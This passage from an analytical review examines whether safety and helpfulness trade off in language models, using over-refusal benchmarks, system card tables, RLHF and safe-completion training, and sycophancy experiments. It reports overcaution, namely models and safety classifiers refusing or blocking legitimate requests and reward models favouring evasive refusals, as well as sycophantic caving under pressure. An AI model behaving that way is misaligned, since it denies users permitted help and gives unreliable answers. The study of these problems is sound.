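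A human check of 50 disagreements, meant to show which judge to trust, favoured the main judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. These counts add up to 88, so they cannot both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases. In SSP-Bench, by contrast, two judges ranked the models almost identically, although one rated an average of 75 per cent of responses safe and the other 96 per cent.

The remaining difference is the choice of models. OR-Bench included seven very cautious models from the Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama 2 generations, which refused at least 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 87 per cent of the hard harmless ones. Including them widened the range of thresholds, which pushes the correlation up. The audit widened the range of discrimination, which pushes the correlation towards zero, by combining Qwen 2.5 models, which did well on both measures, with small regional models such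 as Airavata and Jais, which did badly on at least one.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of the last three differences, and the definition of safety and the choice of models probably contribute most. Nobody knows how much each contributes, because no study has scored the same responses under both definitions. Researchers could do this with little extra work, using responses they have already collected.

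### One model in two settings

Comparing a single model in two settings avoids many of these problems. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a technical report released with the models in September 2026, contains several such comparisons. Anthropic tested its models on harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both through the developer API without a system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with that site's system prompt. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the model responded without giving harmful help.

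| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

In the API columns, the correlation between harmless responses and over-refusal is about 0.2, with an interval from −0.8 to 0.9, which is compatible with almost any relationship. The sample is also effectively smaller than five models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that the two have the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, which Anthropic left out of these tests. Their two rows are therefore repeat measurements of one network.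 Across the four claude.ai rows, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

The table shows no relation between models, but it does show a consistent tradeoff within each model across the two settings. All four models that Anthropic tested in both settings gave more harmless responses on claude.ai, and all four also refused more harmless prompts there. The implied discrimination, d, barely changed for the models where it can be calculated, going from 4.9 to 4.8 for Opus 5 and from 4.4 to 4.6 for Sonnet 5. These values are rough because the bell curve is least reliable at such extreme rates.

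Anthropic attributes the better handling of harmful requests to the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt. That is plausible, but the prompt also contains other product instructions. For some models, the results combine runs with and without extended reasoning, and the available reasoning options may differ between the two settings. Fable 5.1 always reasons before answering in both settings, so its comparison is the cleanest of the four.

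With the system prompt, the share of harmful prompts that received harmful help from Fable 5.1 fell from 5.3 to 0.5 per cent, while over-refusal rose by only a third of a percentage point. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1 per cent of a million sensitive requests were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about 490 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or about seven for each harmful answer prevented. If half were harmful, it would prevent about fourteen harmful answers for every needless refusal.

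In some areas the models had almost no room to improve. On child safety, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to every harmful prompt, both through the API and on claude.ai. Its over-refusal rate on that topic was zero through the API and 0.45 per cent on claude.ai.

The benefits can also be larger in longer conversations than on these single prompts. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time through the API and 94 per cent on claude.ai. The card reports no over-refusal rate for long harmless conversations, so it does not show whether the model also refuses more harmless requests on claude.ai.

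Some failures don't fit the threshold model. Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate through the API, mostly because of prompts about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading can count as harmful help. The model had already refused, so a lower threshold for suspicion would not have fixed the answer. Such failures depend on what the model says after deciding how to respond, which is the idea behind training methods that reward safe answers instead of refusals.

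Low over-refusal rates also make improvement hard to measure. Fable 5.1 scored zero through the API, so this test could not show any further improvement in how the model handles harmless requests. Comparing with older reports won't help, because Anthropic revises its tests between system cards, which changes the scores of earlier models.

### False alarms outside the model

A developer can also put the threshold in a separate program. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, AI systems that screen each request for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged requests through the API were refused unless the API customer had chosen to have Opus answer them.

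The classifiers stopped many legitimate test questions. According to The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35 per cent. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus answered the flagged questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56 per cent and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

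A chart of safety against usefulness that included both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore show a steep tradeoff between them in biology and cybersecurity. Because the two have identical weights, that tradeoff would give no information about what the network itself can do.

Anthropic chose to block some legitimate cybersecurity requests because security work is often dual-use, meaning that the same information helps both attackers and defenders. It published a list of the harms that its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. It counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use, so some of the legitimate requests that defenders have blocked are not counted as errors.

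In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced looser settings that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Users would see far fewer switches on everyday questions such as how to interpret laboratory results.

The September system card describes a more mixed decision on cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers let users search source code for vulnerabilities, and they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. But because the new model is better at cyberattacks, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it did for Opus 5 and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to extract useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker succeeded on two of the dual-use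 questions and none of the harmful ones.

As a model becomes more capable, a missed attack does more damage, so a careful developer may choose to block more harmless requests even if its classifier is as accurate as before. If the developer later blocks fewer harmless requests, the classifier has not necessarily improved, because raising the level of suspicion needed to block a request would have the same effect. To tell the difference, outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

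## Can training make a model more helpful and more harmless at once?

Comparisons of finished models do not show what a different training recipe would have achieved. Since 2022, researchers have tested this directly by changing part of a model's recipe and measuring both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Where the claim came from

The claim that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Anthropic used to train its early assistants, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The assistant is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

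Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs for pay) asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. In training, the other answer counted as the better one.

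To measure the tension, they trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share of harmlessness data from zero to 100 per cent. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. The two rules conflict, since a reward model that has learned only to favour answers that do what the user asks will favour the robbery plan. But one model can learn to favour helpful answers to harmless requests and harmless answers to harmful ones, and reward models trained on a mixture of comparisons largely managed this.

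The tension was also weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model (13 million parameters, or adjustable numbers) but by only 1.5 per cent in their largest (52 billion). They suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would mean better discrimination in the threshold model of refusal.

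Some of the trouble came from how the data was collected. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer at each step, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Answering a harmful request with "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and that is much easier for a model to learn than being useful. Early versions of the assistant also recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

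On ordinary requests, the final assistant shows little sign of being less helpful because it was also trained to be harmless. Crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of professional writers 56 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a version trained only to be helpful. However, most of the prompts were easy, so this test could have missed a loss of helpfulness on harder or more sensitive ones.

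### Mixed goals in small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined the conflict more closely using the same kind of data, which Anthropic has published. They trained 54 small reward models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, a third on helpfulness comparisons, a third on harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. The table shows their average accuracy on four tests of picking the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

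| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| Adversarial instructions | 23% | 74% | 21% |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 91% | 6% | 64% |

Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored 75 per cent when averaged over requests that deserve a refusal and requests that don't, compared with 52 per cent for models trained only on harmlessness and 51 per cent for those trained only on helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova nevertheless conclude that the goals interfere with each other, because models trained on both often did worse than models trained on one. The specialised models are a misleading standard, since those trained on harmlessness almost always preferred a refusal. They judged 99 per cent of the requests that deserve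 a refusal correctly, but only 6 per cent of those that don't.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind each model trained on is a fairer measure of how much mixed training reduces performance. After mixed training, the smallest SmolLM2 model scored 64 per cent, about 6 points below its specialised versions, and the largest scored 73 per cent, only about 1 point below. This fits the earlier finding that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in larger models. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, and its largest model lost about 6 points.

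The adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that looks helpful but does not do what the user asked. Harmlessness training greatly improved reward models' results on these tests, and Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that the training makes a reward model more robust against deception. A simpler explanation is that it taught the models to give low scores to answers that look eager to help, which happens to be right on these tests. On ordinary instructions, where the better answer usually looks better too, the same models scored far below chance. A reward model that could tell whether an answer followed the instruction would beat chance on both kinds of test.

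Tanwar and Atanasova also found that about half of the neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active for either goal were among the most active for both. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model, activity from one specialised model tended to move its accuracy on harmlessness tests in the opposite direction to activity from the other. There was hardly any pattern on helpfulness tests. The two goals therefore seem to compete for some of the same neurons in these small networks, but a larger network may have enough neurons to serve both.

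### Changing the harmlessness data

In Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), humans still judged helpfulness, but an AI model now judged harmlessness according to a short list of written principles.

In the method's first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful prompts, criticises its answers according to a principle and rewrites them. The developers then train a new model on both the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, this new model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI judge picks the less harmful of each pair. The developers train a reward model on the judge's choices and the human judgements of helpfulness, then apply reinforcement learning as before.

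Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than equally helpful older ones. The new models were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections to harmful requests. Anthropic later called this a Pareto improvement and blamed the earlier tradeoff on crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers.

But Anthropic had also changed the grading. It now told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older assistant had learned from data that probably rewarded evasion. The new test therefore penalised the older assistant for behaviour it had learned in training. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, even though it became steadily less harmful on a separate scale of absolute harm from 0 to 4. Part of the reported gain comes from a better definition of a good refusal, and the published ratings don't show how large that part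 is.

The new recipe had tradeoffs too. When the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting model seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Models trained for too long responded harshly to harmful prompts, or assured users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### A straight line in agent training

Safety means something different for agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes medicine but doesn't give the amount. One small model guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. An AI evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

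Plaut then trained small open-weight models on pairs of recorded attempts at the same task to prefer the attempt with the higher score. The score was safety, helpfulness or the average of the two, and some models trained for one goal and then the other. These models' changes in safety and helpfulness fell near a single descending line, even when they trained for both goals at once.

The order of training mattered a great deal. Plaut measured the gap in safety between models trained only for safety and models trained only for helpfulness, then calculated how much of it remained when helpfulness training followed safety training. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the share was 94 per cent at the standard training strength and 90 per cent at a higher one. In a later version, which added a fourth starting model, it was 84 per cent at both. When safety training came second, it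 removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

A model can score high for both safety and helpfulness on these tasks, as some of the models that supplied the training data did. GPT-5, for example, scored 2.3 for safety and 2.7 for helpfulness with one evaluator, and 2.6 and 2.5 with another. The four starting models were about as helpful as GPT-5 or somewhat less helpful, but none scored above 1.8 for safety.

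Across the 28 versions of existing models that Plaut tested without further training, safety and helpfulness were positively correlated, at about 0.4 with one evaluator and 0.5 with the other. Plaut's training recipe therefore produced a steep tradeoff on tasks where safer existing models also tended to be more helpful. The later version of the paper more accurately calls the line a negative correlation instead of a Pareto frontier.

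The way Plaut selected the training pairs may explain why training for both goals didn't work. For the combined goal, the two attempts in a pair had to differ by 2 points in their average score. A perfect attempt averages 3, so it could only be paired with an attempt that averaged 1 or less. But a flat refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5, and an attempt that completes the task unsafely averages 1.5 to 2. The training data therefore left out the most useful comparisons, which pair a safe and helpful attempt with a typical one that is only safe or only helpful. The combined datasets also had only about 2,000 and 3,600 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal. Plaut acknowledges that a lack of data may explain the poor result.

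Other researchers have improved both measures by intervening earlier, during pre-training. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), training on safer rewrites of the original text improved safety but not the overall quality of what the model wrote. Rewarding the model for both raised its safety score from 85.2 under ordinary pre-training to 97.5, and its win rate for quality from 1.3 to 32.4 per cent. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measured willingness to answer harmless requests, which is closer to helpfulness than writing quality is. Models that received safety training earlier in pre-training were more willing to answer these requests than those that received it later.

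### Rewarding safe help instead of refusals

Refusal training teaches a model to comply with requests that seem innocent and refuse those that don't. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed figures for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but flatly refused a slightly reworded request for the same information. OpenAI's alternative, safe-completions, trains a model to consider whether its answer would be safe, instead of relying on its guess about the user's intentions.

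In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full. If the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general information without the operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two scores between 0 and 1. One, s, measures how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy, and the other, h, measures how helpful it is. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two scores:

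r = h × s

These invented scores for a borderline request show the effect:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with a little risky detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward even if it is useful, and a bare refusal gets very little despite being safe. Training therefore strongly favors answers that help safely. But multiplying the scores still allows some tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, and in this example the slightly risky overview scores just above the safe one.

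To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They changed only the type of safety training, keeping its amount, the architecture and the rest of the training data the same. An AI grader then scored both models' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

The model trained on safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign prompts and, overall, on malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on dual-use and benign prompts, and by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4 on malicious prompts. The one setback was a small increase in unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these answers were probably less severe.

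Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, they judged 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of cases, the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent, and the two equally helpful in the rest.

This experiment compares only one pair of models, so it can't show how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training. But it isolates the effect of the safety training much better than the paper's other comparison, between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful than o3, and safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. However, those two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came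 from safe-completions.

### Did helpfulness improve, or did its definition change?

A critic could object that safe-completions redefine helpfulness instead of increasing it. On OpenAI's helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, partial help or a useful alternative scores 3 and a full answer scores 4. In one training example, a user wants to pay for gum and walk out of the shop with a pair of earbuds. The model declines and suggests saving up for them. This may well score higher than a flat refusal, although the user still gets no help with the theft. Much of the large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts probably comes from responses like this.

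The objection matters more when the user has a legitimate reason for asking. A licensed fireworks operator who sent o3 the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question would have received the figures. GPT-5 withheld them and pointed to industry standards and manufacturers' data, which is safer but less helpful to this user.

OpenAI's automated measure of helpfulness can miss such losses because it includes only answers that the grader labels safe. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives 40 full, safe answers that score 4, 40 refusals that score 1, and 20 full but unsafe answers that would also score 4. Its average over the safe answers is 2.5. If new training turns the 20 unsafe answers into safe, partial ones that score 3 and changes nothing else, the measured average rises to 2.6, even though no user gets more help and the average over all 100 answers falls from 2.8 to 2.6.

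This effect probably doesn't explain most of OpenAI's results. The two matched models were about equally safe on malicious prompts, and a gain of more than a point is too large to come from a small change in the set of answers counted. The human reviewers also judged helpfulness regardless of safety and still favoured the new model.

Indirect help also has some value to users. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research in which people viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than answers that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details.

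But partial help is difficult to score. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 frontier models on biology prompts and found that nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help on at least 10 per cent. That help ranged from a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information. A measure that scores all partial help the same would not distinguish a possibly dangerous answer from a possibly useless one.

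Harmless requests avoid most of this dispute, because a model should answer them. But an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless, so *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that also considers whether the answer is helpful and correct. In OpenAI's matched experiment, the gain in helpfulness on benign prompts was small but significant, and safety stayed about the same. The large gain on malicious prompts appears to be stronger evidence, but it is much easier to dismiss as a change of definition.

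## Does a model that resists pressure also resist correction?

Suppose someone asks a model when Rolls-Royce bought the carmaker Bentley. The model correctly answers 1931, but another AI model insists it was 1998. The first model should keep its answer. If the two models' answers were reversed, it should switch to 1931. The example comes from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early attempt to train models both to keep correct answers when challenged and to change wrong ones when corrected.

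Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when others press a wrong one, and receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when offered the right one. Existing models with more resistance often have less receptivity, and several papers conclude that the two trade off. But some training recipes have raised both in the same model, so the tradeoff is not fundamental, at least for the fairly small models in those experiments.

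### What a one-sided test misses

Most tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its users, include only challenges that are wrong. A model with excellent judgement would score 100 per cent, but so would a model that never changed its answer. As with refusals, a developer can improve the score by making the model require a stronger challenge before it changes its answer, or by making it better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Distinguishing between these requires a test that also includes correct challenges.

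In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less sycophantic by adjusting its internal activity. The method passed a one-sided test, but the adjusted model also agreed less often with true statements. One-sided tests remain common. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), which studies how sycophancy emerges in training, defines answer changes in both directions but focuses on those from right to wrong.

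### A tradeoff inferred from nine models

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on general knowledge and safety, using their DuET-PD benchmark. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then received three rounds of messages in favor of the right answer if it had been wrong, or a wrong answer if it had been right. The messages used seven techniques, from simple repetition to appeals to evidence, authority or emotion.

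Tan and colleagues infer a "capability-adaptability trade-off", in which more capable models become less open to correction because they rely more on what they already know. They cite Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that accepted 98.74 per cent of valid corrections on the knowledge questions, and GPT-4o, which accepted 85.32 per cent. The table shows the results for all nine models on these questions.

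| Model | Right at first | Receptivity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 85% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 96% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 95% | 14% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40% | 85% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 98% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 98% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32% | 95% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 24% | 88% | 27% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B differ in developer, size, training data and post-training, so comparing them can't show that capability made GPT-4o less receptive. They also received corrections on different questions. GPT-4o got 44 per cent of the questions wrong, compared with 63 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and the ones it missed were probably harder.

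The other models give the claim little support. Qwen2 7B is small, yet it accepted slightly fewer corrections than GPT-4o (84.95 per cent). GPT-4o mini was more accurate than all seven open-weight models and more receptive than four of them. Across the nine models, the correlation between initial accuracy and receptivity is only −0.19, and without GPT-4o it is +0.35.

Llama-3.1-8B is also a poor example of adaptability, because it accepted 97 per cent of the wrong answers as well as nearly every valid correction. GPT-4o distinguished between the two much better, although it accepted fewer of both.

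The table shows a strong inverse relation between receptivity and resistance, with a correlation of −0.85. The nine models come from only five developers, so they provide less evidence than unrelated models would. But the same pattern appears within the Llama, Qwen and Mistral pairs, where the newer version was more receptive and less resistant than the older one. Tan and colleagues suspect that preference training has made newer models too agreeable, which would amount to a lower threshold for changing an answer.

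### The same inference from newer models

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a similar pattern in four frontier models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that reducing sycophancy risks making models less willing to update when they should.

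Half of the suggestions in this comparison were right and half were wrong, so the rates measure how readily a model changes its answer, not whether it does so at the right times. Shapira and colleagues would reply that a model should give weight to a reliable source even when the source is wrong, because the model cannot detect the error. They acknowledge in a footnote that a model with more confidence in its answers may change them less readily, whoever challenges it.

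The better evidence comes from comparing each model with and without system prompts against sycophancy. Models given these prompts followed both the user and the trustworthy source less often, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The two declines correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models.

*FIGS* (2026) reports a similar result for emotional support. Of eight current models, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic, but it failed to give deserved validation in 26.4 per cent of the relevant conversations. The other seven failed in at most 5.5 per cent, so any tradeoff inferred by comparing the models would depend on Grok alone. But a system prompt that stressed facts reduced sycophancy in all eight models and significantly increased failures to validate in seven.

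### Six ways to resist a crowd

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) is the most thorough study of the two rates. It covers 23 open-weight models from 19 families, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and more than a million graded responses to questions from MMLU (broad knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options).

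Hussain and Nielbo first had each model answer every question alone. They then showed it each question again, with scripted answers attributed to four other AI assistants. If the model had been right, all four gave the same wrong answer, and its resistance was the share of these questions on which it kept its own answer. If it had been wrong, all four gave the right answer, and its receptivity was the share of these on which it switched.

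Under this pressure, models switched from a correct answer to the group's wrong one on 22.8 per cent of MMLU questions, 54.8 per cent of GPQA questions and 71.0 per cent of SimpleQA questions. Peers who said they were absolutely certain persuaded fewer models than peers who simply stated the answer.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of reducing conformity, four from earlier papers and two of their own. The table shows the average percentage-point change in resistance, then in receptivity.

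| Method | What it does | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | Tells the model to focus on the question and the facts | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | Tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
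| Reflection | Tells the model to reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Tells the model to change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | Asks the model to work through the question before answering | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

All of these except reasoning first are "snap" methods, which require an immediate answer. None of the five improved both rates on any of the three tests. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid the tradeoff, but on MMLU it lowered receptivity by about two points for each point of resistance it added, much like Reflection.

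Hussain and Nielbo plotted average resistance against average receptivity and found that the five snap methods and the untreated baseline fell near one descending line, which they call a frontier. The R² was 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA.

These R² values are less impressive than they sound. There are only six points, and each is an average over 23 models, which hides most of the variation. With six points, two unrelated variables would give an R² above 0.66 one time in twenty. A fitted line passes through the middle of its points, so some methods must lie above it. On MMLU, for instance, Question Distillation had about two points more resistance than the line predicts.

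The slopes within single models are much better evidence. When Hussain and Nielbo fitted the same line to each model separately, it sloped downwards for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two tests. Each fit compares a model only with itself, on the same questions, so differences between families can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that these five methods trade resistance against receptivity, but developers could try many other methods.

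### Different questions for each rate

Hussain and Nielbo also report that, across untreated models, resistance on MMLU rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.67) while receptivity fell (−0.42). They take this to mean that whatever helps a model keep a right answer also makes it less likely to accept a correction.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Resistance is measured on the questions a model got right and receptivity on those it got wrong, so models with different accuracy are tested on different questions. A weak model's mistakes include easy questions, where the right answer may be easy to recognize once someone suggests it, while a strong model's mistakes are harder to correct. Receptivity could therefore fall as accuracy rises, even if stronger models were just as likely to accept a correction on the same questions.

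Lucky guesses also distort measures of resistance. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that about 12 per cent of correct answers on MMLU were guesses, and as many as 57 per cent on GPQA. It is reasonable for a model to give up a guess when four peers agree on a different answer, but this counts as a failure to resist. Four wrong peers overturned 15 per cent of the MMLU answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer, and 73 per cent of the rest.

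### Can a model be selective without new information?

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the tradeoff to the information a model has. When it answers immediately, it can only compare its own answer with the group's. Right and wrong peers sound the same, so an instruction to trust peers less applies equally to both. To do better, the model needs new information, such as its own derivation of the answer.

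The reasoning method's results fit this explanation. Hussain and Nielbo divided the 57 MMLU subjects into 20 in which a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mainly on recall. In the derivable subjects, the reasoning method raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the recall subjects, it changed neither by much. It also failed to improve both measures on SimpleQA, where there is nothing to derive, and on GPQA, where the models were right only 37 per cent of the time and probably got most of their derivations wrong.

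They made this division after seeing the overall pattern, which makes it easier to find a difference by chance. But a rater who knew only the written rule agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, and the difference appeared in both halves when they split the subjects. The gain in receptivity is still uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

The models gave their first answers immediately, and Hussain and Nielbo did not test what happened when models reasoned without seeing peers' answers. Some of the gain in receptivity may come from models that solved the problem themselves once they had room to reason, regardless of what the peers answered. This would still be useful in practice, but it would not make the models better judges of other people's claims.

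The explanation is also too strong if taken literally. Even if right and wrong peers sound the same, they name different answers, and a model may find one more plausible than another. Without mitigation, the models adopted the right answer on 60 per cent of the MMLU questions they had missed but gave up only 25 per cent of their correct answers, so they were already somewhat selective. The snap methods made them change their answers less often overall but did not make them noticeably better at choosing when to change.

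The wording of a prompt can sometimes improve both receptivity and resistance. Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a short prompt that told it to consider all the evidence, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be wrong. On safety questions, receptivity rose from 72 to 87 per cent and resistance from 6 to 19 per cent. On knowledge questions, the prompt had almost no effect. The result comes from one model, whose resistance was unusually low to begin with.

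### Room to reconsider

The length of the reply matters too. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested four small models with a challenge that contained no evidence. The user said that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. As before, dropping a right answer counts against a model's resistance. But the user never offers the right answer, so the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers measures self-correction rather than receptivity in the strict sense.

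When challenged on its MMLU answers, Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 per cent of its right ones if it could write at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) before its final answer. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent and abandoned 14 per cent. The challenge slightly reduced accuracy under the shorter limit but raised it by 5.7 points under the longer one. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the share of wrong answers corrected rose from 21 to 50 per cent with the longer limit, while the share of right answers abandoned stayed at 3.6 per cent.

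Lee concludes that the tension between resisting pressure and accepting correction is partly an artefact of cutting models off before they finish reasoning. That seems right, but the first answers in this experiment were also immediate, so some of the improvement may again come from extra reasoning rather than the challenge.

Lee also gives a simple rule for whether such challenges help overall. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that it corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then the challenge raises accuracy when

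a < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the right-hand side is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76 per cent. The model's accuracy was lower, at 66 per cent, so the challenge helped. Resistance matters more as models become more accurate, because they have more right answers to lose. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time benefits from being challenged on every answer only if c is more than 19 times k.

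### Confidence in the truth and sensitivity to pressure

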